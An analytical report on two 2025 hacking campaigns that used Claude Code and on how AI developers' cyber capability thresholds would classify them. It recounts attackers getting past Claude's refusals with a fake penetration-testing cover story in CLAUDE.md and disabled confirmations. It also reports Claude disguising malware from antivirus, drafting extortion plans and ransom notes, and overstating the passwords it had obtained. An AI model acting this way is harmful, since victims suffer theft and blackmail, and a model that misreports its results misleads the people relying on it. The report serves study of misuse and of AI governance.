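# The AI-run hacking and extortion campaigns of 2025 and the autonomy thresholds in AI safety frameworks

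## How a cyberattack unfolds and what a safety framework promises

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, disclosed two hacking campaigns in which the attackers had used Claude to do much of the work. One was a series of data thefts followed by blackmail, which affected at least 17 organisations according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The other was an espionage operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in that operation, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

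By then about a dozen AI developers had published safety frameworks, policies in which a company names the abilities it would consider dangerous in a model and commits to precautions if a model has them. Several of these companies include the ability to carry out a cyberattack from start to finish with little or no human help. People disagree about whether the two campaigns fit that description, and the disagreement is over a few details of how intrusions work, what the software does and what the companies promised.

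### The stages of an intrusion

In this invented example, a group of criminals sets out to rob a garden equipment wholesaler with 300 employees and a customer database. They begin with reconnaissance, which means collecting whatever an outsider can see, such as which of the company's machines can be reached from the internet, what software runs on them, and who works there. They notice a remote-login server that nobody has updated for a year. They then use a known flaw in the old software to get into that one machine, a step called initial access.

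The machine holds nothing of value, but it still stores, in scrambled form, the password of an IT administrator who once logged in to repair it. The criminals copy the password and unscramble it (credential theft). They use it to move from one machine to the next until they reach the server that holds the customer database (lateral movement). CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders who move about with legitimate passwords and the system's own tools may be harder to spot. The criminals then copy the database to a computer of their own (data theft). Finally, they threaten to publish the customers' details unless the wholesaler pays, whereas spies would more likely read the data in secret.

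Professionals divide the sequence into more steps. MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by an American non-profit, has fourteen headings, from reconnaissance to "impact", including separate ones for avoiding detection and keeping a foothold. Intruders also return to earlier steps, since each new password opens machines that need their own reconnaissance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI developers use these lists to work out at which steps a model's help would make the most difference.

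Much of this was automated long before AI agents existed. A scanner tries one internet address after another and lists those that respond. A password cracker makes guesses at high speed, scrambles each one the way the stolen password was scrambled, and checks for a match. Other programs package known break-in methods so that an attacker can use them without understanding them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that criminals who did not care whom they robbed were already scanning the internet in bulk before AI. The spies of 2025 relied mostly on the same ordinary scanners and crackers.

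The older tools left the work in between to people. A scanner might return 400 findings about the wholesaler, and somebody had to see that the neglected login server was the one worth trying. They also had to recognise the administrator's name, guess which server held the customer data, and give up on a route that led nowhere. This work took hours of skilled attention, which limited how many companies a group could attack at once. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to worry about full automation, because an attack that needs no operators could run around the clock against many targets. What matters for the thresholds is therefore whether a model can take over deciding what to do and connecting the steps, since some automation is normal in a cyberattack.

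### Agents, scaffolding and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces text. It could explain the 400 findings, but a person would still have to type the next command. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes another command based on that result.

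Claude Code, the product used in both campaigns, is an agent of this kind for programmers. It runs in a terminal, the window where a user types commands to the operating system, and it can run any command that the user could. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* illustrates the loop with a request to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again. The same loop works for tasks other than programming, including hacking. Given a scanner's findings instead of failed tests, the agent can try something, read the result and try again, which is the work that criminals used to do themselves between running one tool and the next.

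The code around the model is its scaffolding, which Anthropic calls a "harness". Some of it supplies memory, such as a file called CLAUDE.md where a user can put standing instructions that the model receives at the start of every session. Scaffolding also lets the agent split a job among subagents, which are further instances of the model that each work on one piece and return only a summary. It also controls permissions. In the manual setting, Claude Code asks the user before it edits a file or runs a command, while in other settings it takes many actions without asking. How often a human approves an action therefore partly reflects the user's choice of setting, and only partly what the model can do alone.

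Scaffolding matters a great deal in long jobs because models lose track of what they are doing. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a review of the science by experts from some thirty countries, lists the typical failures researchers had seen in attempts at autonomous attacks: issuing irrelevant commands, forgetting where the operation stood, and getting stuck on simple errors until a person stepped in. A program that records every password found so far, and starts the next stage when the last one ends, makes up for some of these failures. The spies of 2025 built such a program around Claude Code. Their results came from the model and the scaffolding together, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

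They connected their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025) compares it to USB-C, the plug that replaced many different cables. Before MCP, developers had to write separate code for each pairing of an AI application with a tool, so five applications and twenty tools could need a hundred connections. With MCP, each application needs one "client" and each tool one "server", or twenty-five pieces in all. The server gives the model a description of what the tool can do, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Most people use servers for calendars and documents, but anyone can write one for any program, including a password cracker.

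### What a framework commits a developer to

The number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). Each framework centres on a promise that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called the capability threshold, the developer will apply certain safeguards before going any further.

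The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, have become the most common kind for cyber risk. It presents them as a workable compromise between thresholds based on training compute, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and thresholds based on the probability and size of the harm, which people care about but nobody can estimate well. For cyberattacks, companies mostly use versions of two capability thresholds: a model that lets people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks, and a model that can carry out a whole attack by itself.

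OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and for Critical it promises them during development too. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Before release, staff run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores count as a warning. An internal committee reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask human experts to look more closely. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

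The testers want to know what a determined attacker could get from the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses and the best scaffolding they have. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of tests as a lower bound, because someone may build better scaffolding later. According to the International AI Safety Report, outsiders have reportedly used scaffolding to get stronger cyber abilities from some models than pre-release tests had measured.

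*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to test AI models before release instead of learning safety from accidents, as most industries did. Some harms from AI might be irreversible or worldwide, which would leave no chance to learn from them, and abilities may improve faster than safeguards. Early testing also matters for models whose files anyone can download, because the developer can't control how people modify or use them after release.

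A threshold can take effect without proof that a model is dangerous. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. If developers applied the same standard to cyberattacks, a real campaign could count toward a threshold without proving beyond dispute that the model was dangerous.

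Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They criticize phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it difficult to tell afterwards whether a company has kept its word. They graded only the documents, so the companies' practices may be better or worse. California nonetheless now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

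### Usage policies

In addition to its safety framework, a developer has a usage policy, a set of rules for customers that typically forbids fraud, malware and breaking into other people's computers. The policy covers what customers do, regardless of how capable the model is. Asking a weak model for a scam email violates the policy, even though it doesn't show whether the model has reached any of the framework's thresholds.

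Enforcement comes mostly after a model is released. Automated classifiers search the traffic for suspicious patterns, investigators follow up, and the company closes accounts, which prevents their further use but does not recover stolen data. In the espionage case, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. According to Anthropic, this deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them. After the extortion campaign, it also banned the accounts involved, began work on a new classifier, and passed technical clues to partners.

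Usage policies and safety frameworks can rely on the same safeguards. OpenAI lists user monitoring among the safeguards that could make a High model safe enough to release, so the same classifier may serve both. But a customer's actions trigger the usage policy, whereas a model's capabilities trigger the framework. OpenAI, for example, forbids the use of its products to manipulate political views and investigates misuse, but it leaves persuasion out of its framework because the harm does not fit its definition of severe. So when Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts, it took no position on whether Claude had crossed a capability threshold.

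### What a developer can see

Most of what the public knows about the two campaigns comes from Anthropic's threat-intelligence reports, in which the company's own investigators describe how people have misused its models. Anthropic publishes them partly so that other companies and governments can recognise the same methods.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers handles all of the model's inputs and outputs. If the garden wholesaler's attackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic could have seen the scan results they gave the model, the commands it wrote, and the time of each. The wholesaler would probably have weaker evidence about the model's autonomy, because its logs would show the commands that arrived but seldom whether a person or a model wrote them. In the espionage case, Anthropic drew its conclusions from the pace and volume of the traffic, which peaked at several operations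 per second, faster than anyone could type.

The developer can observe only that traffic. "We only have visibility into Claude usage", Anthropic wrote. If one of the criminals phoned the wholesaler's help desk and persuaded an employee to reset a password, the developer would know only if someone mentioned it to the model. The same is true of commands the attackers typed themselves, their use of another company's AI model, and whatever they planned among themselves. An estimate of AI's share in a whole operation therefore depends on assumptions about what the developer did not observe.

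Most of the evidence from victims is missing too. They know best how good their defences were, which alarms went off and what the damage cost, but they rarely publish this information. Claude's own reports are an unreliable substitute, because they sometimes listed passwords as obtained that then did not work. Anthropic notified affected organisations and said its investigation had confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

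Such reports also don't show how common these attacks are. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable it has found, not as typical misuse. But in September 2026 it said that the method it had documented in the espionage campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

The attackers of 2025 used a commercial AI model, released under a framework that was supposed to catch dangerous abilities beforehand. Yet the International AI Safety Report, which cites the figure of 80 to 90 percent, found no reported case of a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. Did the campaigns show that a released model could already do what the thresholds describe?

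## What each developer's cyber threshold requires

The attackers used Anthropic's model, but Anthropic had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks in 2025. Anyone asking whether the campaigns crossed a threshold therefore has to use another company's. Those thresholds differ on how much of an attack the model must carry out, what people may still do, how well defended the victim must be, and how much harm must be at stake.

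The three most important frameworks then in force were OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). Google DeepMind replaced its framework on 22 September, about a week after Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign.

### OpenAI's High level

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to do this is to automate end-to-end operations, meaning whole attacks, on "reasonably hardened targets". Another is to find and exploit "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" automatically, which presumably means software flaws that would be useful in a real attack.

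OpenAI's test is whether the model removes a bottleneck, meaning something that keeps attackers from mounting more attacks. The word "including" introduces the two capabilities it lists, so they are examples. For the criminals who robbed the garden wholesaler, the bottleneck was the hours spent reading scan results and deciding where to go next. Suppose they could attack three companies a month by hand and sixty with an agent. On a literal reading, the model behind that agent might count as High even if the criminals still wrote the blackmail letters themselves. A model that could run a whole attack alone, but more slowly and at greater cost than a person, might not count, because the attackers would be no better off.

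OpenAI's concern at High is that a greater volume of existing kinds of attack could upset the balance between attackers and defenders. High therefore doesn't require new techniques, and an agent that used ordinary scanners and password crackers could qualify. The target's defences matter only if the case for High rests on end-to-end operations, because the wording about vulnerabilities doesn't mention them. The threshold doesn't define a "reasonably" hardened target, but the wholesaler, which left a server without updates for a year, probably wouldn't count as one.

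When it published these levels, OpenAI judged that none of its models could yet pose severe cyber risks, even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon. The wording was unchanged in January 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which compares the thresholds of six companies.

### How much human involvement High allows

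A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and develop working exploits for them in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can devise and execute novel strategies for end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal", such as stealing a customer database. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

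The High level contains neither phrase. The omission seems deliberate, because OpenAI's biological thresholds follow the same pattern. Their Critical level includes "without human intervention", and their High level has no similar wording.

The framework's research categories, which are abilities OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, also suggest that the High cyber threshold doesn't require a model to act without human direction. One category is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack, "without being directed by a human", and to deceive people where the attack calls for it. If High already required this, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it separately. OpenAI also says that a model with both High cyber abilities and long-range autonomy poses an extra danger because it might get around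 the company's own monitoring, which implies that a model could have High cyber abilities without long-range autonomy.

This reading is uncertain. OpenAI split long-range autonomy off from an older category called Model Autonomy, whose threat models it considered partly immature. For long-range autonomy, it prescribes a report on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The category may therefore reflect a worry about rogue models and have little to do with how many approvals a criminal gives. Also, in ordinary English, a process that runs automatically from end to end involves no people. The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, is inconsistent on this point. It says the industry's consensus concerns attacks "without human intervention" and later says it concerns "fully, or mostly, automated cyberattacks with minimal human intervention".

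On balance, the High threshold leaves room for some human involvement, but OpenAI doesn't say how much. The bottleneck test offers some guidance. A criminal who spends ten seconds approving each stage hardly limits the number of attacks, but one who has to work out every next step limits it about as much as before.

### Severe harm and the "net new" criterion

OpenAI's thresholds all refer to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A single extortion falls far short of that. If each victim lost $1 million, it would take 200,000 victims to reach $200 billion.

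But a model can reach High without having caused such harm. It needs an ability that would significantly increase the risk of it, and OpenAI notes that new risks may call for safeguards against harms that have never happened. Modest damage in a real attack is therefore weak evidence that the model fell short of the threshold. It's still fair to ask how such attacks could grow to cause that much harm, since otherwise the definition would have no effect. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how to treat help that adds up across many novice attackers, as opposed to help that lets one attacker do enormous damage. OpenAI's concern about the volume of attacks suggests that it would count the combined effect.

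OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria. Testers must be able to measure the capability, there must be a plausible path from it to severe harm, and that harm must meet OpenAI's definition of severe. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, it must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021.

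OpenAI counts the scale, the cost and the type of attacker as part of the outcome, so extortion could be net new even though criminals stole databases and blackmailed their owners long before 2021. One extortion of a garden wholesaler isn't net new, but it might be if the same four people could extort 300 companies in a month, or if someone with no training could do it for $50.

OpenAI uses these criteria to choose which areas to track, however, and it had already chosen cybersecurity, so a model can reach High without a separate finding that what it does is net new. The threshold still involves a weaker comparison with older tools, because it requires the bottlenecks to be "existing" ones. OpenAI's biological High threshold compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, but its cyber threshold has no baseline year.

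### How Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy level

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework. The first, from May 2024, set a "cyber autonomy" level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak defences (Google DeepMind, 2024). The wholesaler with its neglected server is an example of such an organisation. The company acknowledged that people with little expertise could already carry out these attacks, but worried that automation would make them much cheaper and possible on a large scale. A separate "cyber enablement" level covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting a country's critical infrastructure.

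In February 2025 Google DeepMind loosened its autonomy level to cover a model that attackers could use to "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations. It mentioned full automation only as one way to do this. A footnote gave the deletion or theft of critical information as examples of an end-to-end attack, so theft alone could qualify. This was probably the easiest to reach of the thresholds then in force, because people could take part in the attack and the victim could be badly defended.

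The company changed the enablement level to "cyber uplift" and shifted its concern from amateurs to fairly well-resourced attackers. A model reached the uplift level if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less of what they would have cost with the AI of 2024. Such attacks included stealing sensitive information from an organisation with strong defences and causing large and predictable effects on critical infrastructure.

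In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the autonomy level without giving a reason. It keeps a single cyber uplift level, for a model that gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The framework no longer requires a particular reduction in cost or explains what counts as high-impact.

Automation now matters only to the extent that it adds to the expected harm. An agent that continuously stole from small companies without supervision would have met the old autonomy level almost by definition. Under the new wording, someone has to estimate the total damage it would do and decide whether that is severe.

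The new level is easier to reach in one respect, because the company now measures a model's help against a world without generative AI. If a 2024 chatbot had already halved the cost of an attack, that saving would count toward a newer model's uplift under the September text but not under the February text.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the same wording in April 2026. The company raised the recommended security for such a model, adding protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and another covers models that might evade oversight, but none covers cyber. A wave of automated attacks that did serious damage without reaching the severe scale would therefore trigger neither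 kind of level. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, welcomed the tracked levels but criticised the company for not explaining where significant harm ends and severe harm begins.

Google DeepMind can still release a model that reaches the cyber level. It first has to write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal body has to approve it. In the safety case, the company may cite the fact that other companies' public models already offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. It may also consider how often people have misused such models and how much harm they did, so a real campaign can affect the decision to release a model even if it doesn't settle whether the model has reached the level.

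### Anthropic's "Cyber Operations"

The version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that applied to Claude during both campaigns had formal thresholds in two areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the automation of AI research. For these, Anthropic specified which safeguards a model would need, or promised to do so before training or releasing a model that reached the threshold. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on a separate list of abilities that required "significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards.

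Anthropic described the ability as one that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its examples were discovering chains of new zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and conducting extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. The description is broad, since a model could "enhance" an attack by helping a human attacker without automating anything. It's less clear whether theft and spying would count. Copying a database destroys nothing, but spies usually attempt the kind of extensive, hard-to-detect intrusion that Anthropic listed.

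Anthropic said it did not yet know where the cyber threshold should lie or which safeguards it should require. It also thought that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. In the meantime, it promised to consult experts, to consider restricting access to models with advanced cyber abilities or releasing them in phases, and to conduct "either pre- or post-deployment testing", which allowed it to release a model before testing its cyber abilities. If the tests showed that Claude had the relevant ability, the policy required Anthropic to document the result but did not automatically require any particular safeguard.

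The Frontier Model Forum's comparison nevertheless lists this description as Anthropic's cyber threshold. Anthropic had postponed the decision, but readers who know only the comparison might think it had made a promise like OpenAI's.

Version 2.2 remained current until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contained four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in positions of trust, and one for automated research. It has no threshold for cyberattacks and no longer includes the list of abilities to investigate. The changelog mentions no cyber change after February, so Anthropic presumably dropped the cyber entry in the rewrite, three months after it reported the espionage campaign.

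The omission may reflect the purpose of the document more than Anthropic's view of cyberattacks. The policy now deals with what the company calls catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic handles legal duties, including those under the Californian law on safety frameworks, in separate documents, which may treat cyber risk differently. It also publishes regular risk reports, which must cover the dangers behind the four thresholds and may cover others. Still, Anthropic did not turn its cyber entry into a threshold in its main safety policy, although it had the most detailed knowledge of the two campaigns.

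### Meta, Amazon and Microsoft

Meta gives the most concrete description of a hardened target. Its "Cyber 1" threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, is the automated end-to-end compromise of a "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment". The examples of best practice are installing all available updates and using multi-factor authentication, which would rule out many easy victims, including the wholesaler. But the Forum finds little general agreement on what best practice in security is, so people could still disagree about whether a company with all its updates and a careless IT department qualifies.

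Meta has two other cyber thresholds. Cyber 2 concerns automatically finding and reliably exploiting critical zero-day vulnerabilities in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. Cyber 3 concerns widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. Meta defines all its cyber thresholds by outcome, so it has to judge how much a model would contribute to that outcome. Like OpenAI at the High level, Meta refers to automation without saying whether a person may approve each stage.

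Amazon's threshold applies to a model that would let a moderately skilled person, such as somebody with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, discover new and valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. It has little to do with whole attacks. Amazon counts only help beyond what other publicly available research and tools provide, so a model has to do more to reach the threshold as public tools improve. With a baseline fixed in 2021, the requirement would stay the same.

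Microsoft defines four levels and names automation only at the second lowest, Medium, where a model partly automates separate tasks such as choosing and planning targets but doesn't execute the attack. At High, a model gives people of low to medium skill meaningful help in mounting highly disruptive or destructive attacks. At Critical, it helps people of low skill find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or enables well-resourced experts to carry out novel strategies against hardened targets. A model could reach High or Critical only by giving advice, with people typing every command.

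Microsoft's mention of experts is unusual. According to the Frontier Model Forum, frameworks mostly concern help for people with little skill and generally don't discuss what highly skilled, well-resourced groups might do with a model, although those groups may be able to cause the most harm. Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign to a state-sponsored group. Thresholds for helping novices don't fit such attackers well, so any argument that the campaign crossed a threshold has to rely mainly on automation.

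### Two attacks under the different thresholds

Suppose a criminal gave an agent only the garden wholesaler's name, and the agent carried out the robbery by itself. Under Google DeepMind's May 2024 text, this would be strong evidence that the model had reached the autonomy level. The same would be true under the February 2025 text if the agent made such attacks drastically cheaper. The robbery would not meet Meta's Cyber 1 or OpenAI's Critical level because the server was neglected. The Critical level requires a hardened target and, for whole attacks, a novel strategy. OpenAI's High level is harder to apply. The wholesaler was probably not reasonably hardened, but a model that could do this to every neglected company in the country might still have removed a bottleneck.

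An agent might instead break into a well-defended bank while its operator approves each stage. Neither of Google DeepMind's autonomy levels would cover this attack, because of the bank's defences. Meta's Cyber 1 and OpenAI's High level could apply if an attack with approvals still counts as automated from end to end. OpenAI's Critical level would probably not apply, because the operator supplies more than a goal.

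The table compares the thresholds on the four points. "Not stated" means that the developer's wording for the threshold doesn't address the point.

| Threshold | Degree of automation | Human involvement allowed | Hardness of target | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Removes a bottleneck, for example by automating end-to-end operations or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened" for end-to-end operations; not stated for vulnerabilities | Significantly greater risk of severe harm |
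| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Develops zero-day exploits, or devises and executes novel end-to-end attacks | None for exploits; a high-level goal for attacks | Hardened | Risk of severe harm from a new kind of threat |
| Google DeepMind, cyber autonomy (May 2024) | Full | None implied | Weak defences | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, cyber enablement (May 2024) | None required | An amateur may conduct the attack | Not stated | Severe attacks, such as disrupting critical infrastructure |
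| Google DeepMind, cyber autonomy (February 2025) | Enough to cut the cost of end-to-end attacks drastically | Some | Weak defences | Theft or deletion of critical information, for example |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift (February 2025) | None required; costs must fall to a tenth or less | Any amount | Strong defences or critical infrastructure, for example | High-impact attacks |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift (September 2025, unchanged in April 2026) | None required | Any amount | Not stated | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
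| Anthropic, Cyber Operations (May 2025; no formal threshold) | Enhances or automates attacks | Any amount | Not stated | "Sophisticated destructive" attacks |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |
| Meta, Cyber 1 (January 2026) | End-to-end compromise | Not stated | Best practice, such as full updates and multi-factor authentication | Compromise of a corporate-scale network |
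| Meta, Cyber 2 (January 2026) | Discovery and exploitation of zero-days | Not stated | Popular software that follows best practice | Not stated |
| Amazon (January 2026) | Development and use of exploits for new vulnerabilities | A moderately skilled person may take part | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, High (January 2026) | None required | A person of low to medium skill may conduct the attack | Not stated | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
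| Microsoft, Critical (January 2026) | None required | A novice or an expert may conduct the attack | Hardened, if the attacker is an expert | Not stated |

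## The data extortion campaign reported in August 2025

The first campaign Anthropic disclosed was much like the robbery of the garden wholesaler. A criminal looked for organisations with a weak point in their remote-login systems, copied their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services, religious institutions, a defence contractor and a financial institution. According to Anthropic, the stolen data included Social Security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules.

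The criminal threatened to expose victims' data rather than encrypting their files and selling them the key, as in traditional ransomware, so restoring files from a backup would not have helped. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin and were occasionally higher.

The figure of at least 17 organisations is uncertain as a count of victims, because some of them may have lost nothing. In its August report, Anthropic described the campaign as "potentially affecting" them. Anthropic (2025) wrote in a website summary that the criminal "targeted" them, while The Japan Times (2025) reported that the scheme had "impacted" them.

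The dates are unclear too. The August report places all 17 organisations within "just the last month", but the operation lasted more than three months according to Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers*. In November, Anthropic dated its findings to June. Seventeen organisations is about one every two days over one month, or one every five days over three months. Both accounts could be right if the 17 were only the final month's victims, but then the total would be higher. The pace matters because OpenAI's High threshold depends on whether a model removes a limit on the number of attacks.

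Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual hacker outside the United States, Gizmodo reported.

### The operator's instructions

The operator ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that includes security testing tools, and put standing instructions in a CLAUDE.md file. The file contained a cover story that the operator was testing companies' network security under official support contracts, along with detailed attack methods and rules for prioritizing targets.

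Klein and his colleague Alex Moix explained in a video about the case (transcript on Hugging Face) that the cover story helped the operator get past both Claude's training to refuse such work and the safeguards behind that training. One of them said the operator had "found the right prompt and put it in the right place".

Anthropic published a simulated version of the file, with short descriptions in place of most of the contents. It has headings for connecting to a victim's network, listing the user accounts and collecting passwords, as well as a seven-step checklist for each new network. It also has reminders to stay hidden and a request for answers in Russian. If the real file was similar, the operator had worked out much of the method before Claude started on any particular victim.

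A second simulated document, a summary of one session, suggests that the operator had switched off the confirmations that Claude Code normally requires, and wanted it to act "without hesitation" and go on to the next victim when it had finished. So nobody was approving each command, but the operator could still read the results and type a new instruction at any time.

According to the same summary, Claude broke in using "supplied access details", so the operator may have provided the way in, at least in some cases. This fits Anthropic's later statement that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs (virtual private networks), which let employees reach their organisation's internal systems from outside. A criminal with a working VPN password can do the same.

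Anthropic called the file "simply a preferential guide" and said that Claude still decided how best to penetrate each network. In the video, the investigators added that the operator had encouraged Claude to use whatever else it knew and to keep trying until it succeeded. The file therefore counts as human planning, but the operator had to do most of that planning only once for all 17 victims.

### From the first scan to the ransom note

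Claude Code began by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the machines that accept outside connections. It wrote scripts to collect information about them and sorted the results by country and type of technology. Anthropic wrote that Claude Code found vulnerable systems "with high success rates" but did not give the rates.

The operator did not care much who the victims were. In the video that Hugging Face transcribes, the investigators said the operator targeted organisations with a certain type of VPN, for which the operator might already have had passwords or expected to guess them. Bulk scanning predates AI agents, so this stage is weak evidence of a new ability, although Claude saved the operator from writing the scripts.

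Claude's help inside the networks is more significant, because it involved the kind of judgement that people using scanners and password crackers had to supply themselves. Claude picked out the important machines, such as those that manage user accounts or hold databases, and extracted several sets of passwords. It also advised on how to gain greater privileges and move to other machines.

Few of the criminals Anthropic caught used AI in this way. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned in the year to March 2026. Only 54 had used Anthropic's models for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's network, while 574 had used them to prepare for attacks by developing tools such as malware. The accounts are not a random sample, because the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify.

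The extortionist also used Claude for preparation. Claude altered an existing program for concealing network traffic so that Windows's built-in antivirus would not recognise it, and wrote new code for the same purpose. When the first attempts failed, it came up with other disguises. Anthropic did not say whether Claude noticed the failures itself or the extortionist reported them. If the extortionist had to test each version and describe what went wrong, this stage was closer to ordinary programming help than to an autonomous attack.

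Claude then extracted the data and sorted it by what could be sold or used for blackmail. One victim was a church. According to the investigators in the video, Claude searched its network for the computers of administrators and financial staff, and found information about donors and members. The operator then asked Claude to analyse the data and devise an extortion scheme. Claude suggested threatening to reveal who had given money and how much, since the church might pay to protect its parishioners from exposure.

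To set the ransom demands, Claude analysed the victims' stolen financial records and calculated what they might pay. It then wrote ransom notes that included exact financial figures, the number of employees, and threats of trouble under the victim's industry regulations. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time, and appeared when the victims' machines started up.

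Claude also wrote what Anthropic called "profit plans". The simulated example lists four options and recommends starting with the first: blackmail the organisation, sell the data, blackmail individual donors, or combine these. The list suggests that someone else was meant to choose, but Anthropic did not say how often the operator overruled Claude, or who dealt with victims after they received a note. Ransom negotiations can take a lot of time, and if the operator handled them alone, Claude's share of the whole crime would be smaller than its share of the hacking.

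### The "vibe hacking" label

Anthropic called the operator's approach "vibe hacking". The name comes from vibe coding, a term the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. *Vibe Coding* (2026) defines vibe coding as building software by telling a language model what to make and trying out the result without looking at the code. It requires no knowledge of programming.

The term "vibe hacking" was in use before Anthropic's report. On 4 June 2025, Dozier (2025), in *What do you think about this???*, forwarded a Wired article about the rise of vibe hacking to a university mailing list. In Anthropic's video, a speaker called vibe hacking the "evil twin" of vibe coding and said that the person doing it did not need the technical skills.

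The label fits the extortion campaign only partly. The operator gave instructions in ordinary language and let Claude carry them out. But the operator also supplied a checklist of attack methods, and so probably knew something about hacking, unless they had copied the list or asked an AI model to write it. Anthropic called the operator "a sophisticated cybercriminal".

The same August report describes a better example of a novice, a criminal who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and who, according to Anthropic, could not have built or repaired its main components without Claude. The extortion campaign is better evidence that AI lets one capable criminal do the work of several, so it is more relevant to thresholds about automation and scale than to those about helping people with little skill.

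### From "end-to-end" to "in the loop"

Anthropic's August report is inconsistent about how much Claude did by itself. It describes the AI as both a "technical consultant" and an "active operator". It describes the AI's role as "enhanced capability" in reconnaissance and "direct operational support" in the intrusions. In the later stages, the role becomes "automated analysis" of the data and "automated generation" of the extortion material. Elsewhere, the report describes Claude as making "both tactical and strategic decisions", including whom to target.

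These descriptions are partly compatible. An agent that chooses which machine to try next is making a tactical decision while also supporting the person who gave it the job. The claim that the agent made strategic decisions is harder to accept as stated, because the operator had chosen extortion as the aim, written rules for ranking targets and picked a type of VPN. The agent's choice of threat and ransom for each victim is probably the best example of a strategic decision.

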